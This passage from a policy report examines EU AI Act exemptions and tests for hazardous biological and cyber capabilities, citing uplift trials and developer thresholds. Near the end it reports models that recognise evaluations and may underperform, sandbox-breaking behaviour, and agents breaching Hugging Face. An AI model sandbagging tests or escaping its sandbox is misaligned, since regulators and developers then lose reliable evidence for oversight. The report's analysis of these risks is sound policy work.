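- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's earlier assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
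- prepares for an assessment that the list covers.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever its task. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will do a job. The exclusion matters a great deal in recruitment:

| What the system does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Converts job applications into one format | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
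| Polishes the wording of a manager's finished report on an interview | Exempt, as an improvement to completed work |
| Translates applications before a recruiter reads them | Exempt, as a preparatory task |
| Ranks applicants by how well they are likely to perform | High-risk, because it profiles them |

The provider decides whether the exception applies and must document its reasoning before selling the system. It must also register the system in an EU database and show the documents to national authorities on request. The authorities therefore know that an exempt system exists, whereas EPA does not know about a polymer that a company certifies itself. But nobody has to check the provider's reasoning before the system goes on sale.

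The exception depends on the system's intended purpose, as described by the provider. According to law firm Gowling WLG's summary, *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, the draft guidance says providers cannot avoid the high-risk class through disclaimers or narrow descriptions if customers will realistically use the system for a high-risk purpose. The Commission was due to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026 but issued only a draft in May.

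The Commission had also proposed to drop registration for exempt systems. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, kept the requirement but removed two of the nine entries on the original form, which appears in Statewatch's *Annex II*. A provider no longer has to summarise why its system is not high-risk or list the member states where it sells the system. It still has to name the condition it relies on and describe the system's purpose, and its duty to document its reasoning has not changed.

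The shorter registration form saves a provider very little, since it has to write the reasoning down anyway, but it makes wrong exemptions harder to find. A journalist or a rejected job applicant can see that a company claimed a "preparatory task" but not why. A national authority cannot tell from the register which exempt systems companies sell in its own country. The Commission must delete any of the four conditions for exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that this is necessary to protect people, and the shorter form gives outsiders less material for gathering such evidence.

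The Omnibus also postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then stays outside the high-risk rules unless its provider significantly changes the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies therefore have a reason to sell systems before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards, much as American manufacturers do with their older PFAS exemptions.

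### A biology model outside the class

Under the Act, the Commission can class a model as posing systemic risk only if it is general-purpose, so a dangerous specialised model can fall outside that class. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap using ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user enters what they know about a protein, such as part of its sequence or its function, and the model fills in the rest. ESM3 has three versions, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Anyone can download the smallest, while the developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the other two only through an online service with safety filters.

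Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing and building the agent. They based this on the model's documentation rather than experiments, and they cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the risk. EvolutionaryScale has said that it filtered the training data for the downloadable version to make it worse at handling proteins of concern. ESM3 may therefore be fairly harmless, but the Act does not require anyone to check.

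The main obstacle to classing ESM3 as a general-purpose model is that it generates protein sequences, while the Commission's rough test requires text, speech, images or video. The guidelines also give models of weather or physical systems as examples of models that are too narrow. The Act itself is less clear. Its preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters that are trained on a large amount of data should count as general, which could include ESM3. Its criteria for designating models with systemic risk also mention biological sequences, so the legislators had thought about biology.

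Qureshi and colleagues write that the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, which would put it well above the 10^23 line for general-purpose models. That figure probably belongs to the largest version. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (here, a unit of protein data). To reach 1.07 × 10^24 operations, the smallest version would have needed about 165 passes through its 771 billion tokens, and the largest only about 2.4. At 2.4 passes, the smallest would have taken about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, which is below the 10^23 line. If so, the smallest version, which has the fewest controls on its use, is also the furthest below the Act's thresholds.

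The guidelines are not binding, and they allow that, in exceptional cases, a model that fails the rough test may still be general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues therefore want the Commission to read "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3 and revise the guidelines to match. The Commission could do this without new legislation, but it would have to defend its reading if EvolutionaryScale went to court, and calling a protein model general-purpose stretches the term. Amending the Act so that the Commission can designate any sufficiently dangerous model would be sounder but would take longer.

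### Open-source models

Designating ESM3 would do little about the copies of its smallest version that people have already downloaded. The Act's exemption for open-source models has the same problem.

The exemption covers general-purpose models that a developer releases under a free and open-source licence and does not monetise. The model's parameters, and information about its design and use, must be public. The developer does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data.

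The exemption ends when a model falls into the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of such models must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure safety and security, even if the models are open-source. This limit is sensible because publishing a model's files gives other companies much of the information they would get from the documentation, but does not make the model less dangerous.

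The limit works best for models above 10^25 operations, because the developer knows before release that the exemption will not apply. A smaller model may be found dangerous only after release. The Commission can then designate it and, under Article 93, ask the developer to withdraw or recall it, but neither step removes copies that people have already downloaded. The rule that safeguards don't count in a rebuttal is especially important for downloadable models, because users can remove the safeguards.

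*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes how Italy banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, but people could still download the model. The Act applies to foreign developers who place models on the European market and requires them to appoint an EU representative, but a representative cannot control copies that other people pass on. CEPS proposes putting duties on the platforms that host the files, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. That would make a banned model harder to find, but would not reach copies that people already have or share directly.

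### Proportionality and acceptable risk

EU laws must be proportionate, meaning they must go no further than their aims require. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe the high-risk class as "limited and proportionate". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, finds proportionality throughout the Act, which bans a few uses of AI, regulates high-risk ones heavily, requires only disclosure for others such as chatbots, and leaves most alone. He calls the freedom of most AI systems from the Act's duties a "broad safe harbour".

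Costs and benefits influenced how the legislators sorted uses into these groups, but it is less clear whether they matter when a provider judges a single system. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until those that remain are acceptable, but does not define "acceptable". Teichmann interprets the term using a principle from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

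The Act's text gives this reading only limited support. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, without mentioning benefits, and Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, without mentioning cost. By contrast, American pesticide law and Article 60 of the EU's chemicals law both explicitly mention benefits.

Suppose a credit-scoring system wrongly rejects 200 people a year, and a €5 million redesign would cut that to 190. Over ten years, the redesign would cost €50,000 for each wrong rejection avoided. The provider could probably decline to make the change on Teichmann's reading, but might have to make it on a literal reading of "technically feasible". A court would have to decide which reading is correct.

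Proportionality has a clearer effect on paperwork. Under the Omnibus, small and medium-sized companies can submit simplified technical documentation, and a provider can scale its quality controls to its size. The level of protection must stay the same.

Harm to people's rights is harder to weigh than financial loss. Teichmann points out that the Act sets no numerical limit on bias or intrusion into privacy, and leaves standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time. Until they do, a provider of a listed system cannot be sure how much bias is acceptable, which gives it another reason to claim that the system's task is only preparatory.

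## Testing whether an AI model lacks a hazardous capability

Most American and European rules for AI models use proxies for danger, such as training compute, revenue or similarity to an earlier model. An exemption based on what a model can do, like the one California dropped from SB 1047, needs a test that can show the model lacks a hazardous capability and that costs much less than full review. Researchers have worked hardest on such tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

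### Ruling out and ruling in

An easy test is better at showing that a model lacks a hazardous capability than at showing that it has one. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about growing cells is unlikely to be able to coach a beginner through making a virus, because the coaching takes that knowledge and much more. But a model may answer every question correctly and still be no help in a laboratory. Developers say they have "ruled out" a hazard when a model does badly on tasks that any dangerous model could do. To rule a hazard in, they need evidence that the model actually helps people cause harm.

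Suppose one new model in ten is hazardous, and 99% of the hazardous models and 60% of the harmless ones score above a threshold on an easy test. A model that scores below the threshold has about a 0.3% chance of being hazardous. A model that scores above it has about a 15% chance, not much more than the 10% before the test.

The low figure depends on 99% of hazardous models scoring above the line. If only 80% do, perhaps because the testers wrote poor prompts, a model with a low score still has a 5% chance of being hazardous. A low score is also weaker evidence of inability here than in most exams, where candidates want a high mark. Because a low score earns the exemption, a developer that tests its own model has little reason to get the best out of it.

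### From question sets to laboratories

Question sets are the cheapest tests. If a model writes 10,000 tokens in answer to each of 300 questions, at $25 per million tokens, one run costs $75. Writing good questions costs far more, but it only has to be done once.

Leading AI models now do well on question sets that test for hazardous biological knowledge. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that they score about 52% on a practical virology test from the non-profit SecureBio, while experts average about 22%. The best models have also reached the ceiling on an older set of questions about planning a biological attack. Question sets can therefore still rule out a hazardous capability in a small or old model, but not in a leading one, even if that model is harmless.

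Expert exercises are harder and more expensive. In November 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for vetted users, with 16 participants on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria and 16 on one about rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders thought reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, but no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If every participant worked the full 16 hours at $200 an hour, their time would cost about $100,000, not including the graders' pay.

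These exercises are easier to interpret with a comparison group. In 2024 the research institute RAND had teams plan an attack on paper, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. The two groups' plans were about equally viable. Anthropic has run trials in which people write laboratory protocols with or without its models. According to Anterola and colleagues, scores with Claude Opus 4 were 1.82 times as high as scores without it. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the doubling that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and no confidence intervals were given, so the differences between the three results may be due to chance, and the true ratio for Opus 4.5 could easily be 2.

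The most direct test is to put people in a laboratory, give a random half of them the model, and count how many succeed.

### Tying a line to harm

A trial can serve as an entry condition only after someone decides how much help from a model is too much. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates how many deaths a given amount of help would cause. He considers only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are started by "lone wolves", which he defines as groups of up to five people acting without an organisation or a state.

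AI would cross his threshold if, in a randomised trial, it raised by ten percentage points the share of graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and if it also helped people write attack plans that a panel of experts finds satisfactory. He then multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the education and money, the share who could make the virus, the share of those who could do so in practice without the authorities stopping them, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

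| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, before and after AI crosses the line | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.1%, 1% |
| Could also succeed in practice | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million, before and after | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.02 |

If a release has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, these rounded figures give a yearly epidemic risk of about 0.17% before and 1.4% after. Righetti's simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each input, gives 0.15% and 1.0%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and he values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. OpenAI's safety framework uses the same amount to define severe harm. If AI also helped people find new viruses, he estimates expected deaths could reach 50,000.

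On the table's rounded figures, nearly half of the increase comes from assuming that the share of graduates and other people who would try doubles, rather than from greater skill. No laboratory trial could check that assumption.

The estimates are also very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the model. In their median estimates, the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6% and deaths rise from 2,000 to 8,000. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the summary on its website, has the same percentages as the reviewers but about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion.

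These differences hardly matter for the design of a safe harbour. If a hazardous model does $100 billion of harm and the other figures in the first break-even example stay the same, the short test can miss at most about one hazardous model in 440. If the harm is $50 billion, it can miss about one in 220. There is no evidence that any existing test meets either limit.

### The 2026 laboratory trial

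*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Righetti was one of its two senior authors. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants received no training in laboratory methods and had to work out for themselves how to do tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that researchers consider safe to handle.

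The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group learned to grow cells, 69% against 55%, though chance could explain the gap. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

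Whether this result rules out a hazardous capability depends on where the threshold is set. A rough calculation from the counts puts the true difference in success rates on the core tasks between ten percentage points in favour of the internet group and seven in favour of the AI group. The trial therefore excludes a ten-point rise from AI for these tasks, people and models, but not a doubling of the success rate. The researchers had expected 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

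Ruling out smaller effects would take much larger trials. If AI made no difference, researchers would need about 6,500 people to have a 90% chance of excluding a rise of two percentage points. If harm scales with the number of capable people, a rise of that size would still cause about $20 billion of harm a year on Righetti's estimate. Even the trial of 153 people took some 22,600 hours of participants' time. At an assumed $25 an hour, participants' pay alone would have cost about $570,000, before laboratory, materials and staff costs.

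The tasks also differed from those in Righetti's line. They were simpler than recovering influenza, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Righetti had also proposed a period of three months. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

Their warning looks right, because the models have since improved. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the trial's chat transcripts for SecureBio and RAND. They found that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA, and that 2026 models were more accurate. Part of the apparent difficulty of practical work therefore came from bad instructions, which better models can fix.

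Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is weak protection. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected. But few people in either group completed the whole sequence. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested 2026 models yet, so nobody knows how much of the remaining difficulty these models remove.

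A trial like this is too slow to decide whether each new model qualifies for the safe harbour. It ended in August 2025, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, the models it tested were already out of date. Trials are more useful for calibrating cheaper tests, because they can show which scores on a question set correspond to no real help in a laboratory.

### A common threshold

Each company currently sets its own thresholds, and Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum for all of them. Like Righetti, they estimate the harm AI adds by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracting the harm that would happen without AI.

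They decline to set a numerical threshold for biology because sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to check an estimate against, and no existing test both covers the whole process from idea to attack and is hard enough for the best models. Instead, they describe what a threshold would need. Experts would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage, and the model would cross the threshold if the combined estimate exceeded a ratio fixed in advance, such as two. The gains would have to come at the practical stages, where most attempts now fail, so a high score on a question set would not be enough.

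A doubling is a much stricter threshold than Righetti's. With his figure for science graduates, it would be a rise from 1% to 2%, which is one percentage point compared with his ten. Any affordable laboratory trial would be too small to detect that rise, so the stricter threshold would rest almost entirely on expert opinion.

Cybersecurity has more data, and one calculation puts the extra harm from offering the most advanced models to the public at about $68 billion a year. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. It compares the extra harm with $1 billion, the damage at which laws in California and New York call an AI risk catastrophic. The calculation leaves out any benefit from defenders using the same models, and its inputs are meant to be illustrative.

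The estimated harm depends heavily on who can use the model. It fell clearly below $1 billion only if the company kept the model internal, though limiting access to vetted customers might also bring it below that threshold if independent audits showed that the controls worked. The same model could therefore qualify for a safe harbour under one form of release and fail under another. EPA's low-release exemption similarly depends on exposure to a chemical as well as the chemical's properties.

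### How developers have classed their models

OpenAI rates models "High" in biology if they give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" if they could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. It has separate High and Critical levels for cybersecurity. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Google has a single level for biological and similar weapons.

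| Date | Model | Developer's classification |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CB-1, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High in biology, as a precaution |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Below Google's level |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical in cybersecurity |

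The precautionary entries record failed attempts to rule out a hazard. OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High level, but treated the model as if it did. Google, which defines its threshold by additional expected harm, judged that a later model fell below it. The companies may have been equally careful but asked different questions. Even so, a law that relied on their classifications would have exempted one company's model and not the others'.

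On 7 August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra and slowed its work on the model (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Within a month, after further tests, OpenAI concluded that the model had them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, explains that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's previous specialised model for security researchers, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated only High.

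In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach CB-2 because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the failings that had kept the older model out of CB-2. Those failings limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed it. He compares the steady rise in the results to a frog in slowly heating water.

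Developers have also been revising their definitions of hazardous capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed CB-1, and that many models already met CB-2 on a literal reading. By August it had updated the CB-2 threshold, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). OpenAI began rewriting its own framework the same month, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). It is sensible for a company managing its own risks to revise a definition that fits badly, but a legal safe harbour could not work this way, because those who benefit from the exemption would be writing its entry conditions.

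### Which models could still qualify

A safe harbour limited to models that cannot help novices make biological weapons would exclude the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which the companies have treated as able to give such help since 2025. The models that still qualified would be small, old or narrow, or trained on data with most of the biology removed.

The group shrinks as open models, which anyone can download, catch up. By a commonly cited estimate, they trail the best closed models by about four months. With that lag, open models would have matched Claude Opus 4 in about September 2025 and would match GPT-6 Astra in about January 2027. The estimate is for general ability, so an open model could take longer to catch up in virology or hacking if its developer filtered the training data. Even so, a model that is well behind the leaders at the end of 2026 is probably more capable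 than the ones that prompted the first precautionary classifications.

A line drawn at CB-2 has the opposite problem, because by the companies' own assessments it would exempt nearly every leading model from review for biological risk, including models that may give novices substantial help. Neither line does much to separate dangerous large models from harmless ones. A safe harbour would be most useful between the two lines, but the tests are weakest there.

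The baseline also matters. OpenAI defines its High level by how much a model helps people compared with the tools available in 2021, so a new model can be High even if it adds nothing to what people can already download. Developers of open models can fairly object that reviewing such a model prevents little harm. But a baseline that includes every available model would repeat the flaw in SB 1047, where one wrongly exempted model could justify exempting the next.

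Conditions on access might help when a developer cannot show that its model lacks a hazardous capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which experts considered AI that enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza. They predicted that two measures together would bring the risk back close to its original level: keeping the leading models closed and protected against users who try to get round their safeguards, and making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. These are forecasts, and a developer that publishes its model's files cannot meet a condition that the model stay closed.

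### How a clearance expires

An AI model's capabilities can change after release, unlike a chemical's molecular weight. The most obvious reason is further training, which the Assembly committee had already raised as a concern about SB 1047. Someone can teach a model virology after it passes the test, and the developer can control who does so only if people must use the model through an online service.

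Better tools have a similar effect without changing the model. A model that makes mistakes without tools may avoid them once it can search databases, run programs or check its own work. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems, released since their trial, that make far fewer errors when analysing genetic sequences. Users also learn, so people who have used AI for years may get more out of the same model. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

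A regulator can allow for improvements after testing with a safety margin. Suppose the threshold is 22%, the experts' average on a virology test, and a new model scores 15%. If further training adds five points and better tools add another five, the model reaches 25%, above the threshold. A regulator who expected ten points of improvement should have required a score below 12%. For a closed model, the regulator could retest every six months and keep the margin small. An open model's files stay in circulation permanently, so its margin has to cover every later improvement people might make, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

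A clearance can also be wrong from the start if a model behaves differently under test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both versions of Anthropic's newest model were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and its August risk report lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes. Anterola and colleagues suggest that awareness of being tested could explain why Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful than its predecessor.

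Such underperformance directly undermines a rule-out. In the example of the easy test, if one in ten of the hazardous models that could score above the line scores below it because it recognises the test, the chance that a low-scoring model is hazardous rises from 0.3% to about 3%. Underperformance affects a rule-in much less, because a model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks. Testers can make underperformance harder, for instance by training a copy of the model to do its best on similar tasks, but this brings the cost closer to that of full review.

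### Who has to prove what

The nine successes in the 2026 trial show no significant difference between the groups, but they are also compatible with the model doubling a novice's chances. Whether to exempt the model therefore depends on the burden of proof. A regulator who presumes a model harmless until the evidence shows otherwise would exempt it, while one who presumes a doubling until the evidence rules it out would send it to full review.

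Those who would put the burden on developers point out that a developer knows its model best, can pay for the tests and gains from the exemption. A wrong exemption for an open model is also permanent. SB 1047 took this approach by requiring "reasonable assurance" from developers. OpenAI has moved the same way in its internal rules. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because more time was needed to meet the company's standards. When a company does this voluntarily, it can also decide for itself when the safety case is good enough.

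One objection to placing the burden of proof on developers is that nobody can prove a negative, so a developer will always fail if the reviewer is cautious enough. OpenAI's precautionary classification of GPT-5 gives this some support, since the company placed the model in the High class without definitive evidence that it belonged there. A university or a small open-source project might give up trying to meet that burden.

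Sceptics also say that the evidence of danger has been thin. A December 2024 review by researchers from universities and AI companies, later published at a conference (Peppin et al., 2025), concluded that current models "do not pose an immediate risk". The forum essay *how to solve ai biosecurity* notes that OpenAI had reversed its own reassuring assessment by April 2025. To people who worry about AI, this shows how quickly a finding of safety goes out of date. But the companies changed their assessments before anyone had shown that the models clearly helped novices in a laboratory, and the trial that summer did not show this either.

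A regulator could avoid part of this dispute by fixing the acceptable risk before testing begins. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose this for systems such as automatic brakes. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions of use, and a statistical test then puts an upper limit on the system's true failure rate. For example, if 300 random trials produce no failures, the true rate is probably below 1%. The developer still has to produce the evidence, but knows in advance how much is enough.

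Their method would not work for weapons, because it measures accidental errors, not deliberate misuse. They cite research in which small changes of wording switched leading models between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time, and a person looking for harmful advice would not choose questions at random. The same order of steps could still be used. A legislature could decide, for example, that a two-point rise in novices' success is tolerable and a ten-point rise is not. A scientific body could then set the question-set score that keeps a model below the limit.

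Someone would also have to fund and run the tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of two funders of the 2026 trial, though the researchers kept control of its design. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies could therefore provide up to two-thirds of the funding for a lab that is supposed to prevent their models from helping people build weapons.
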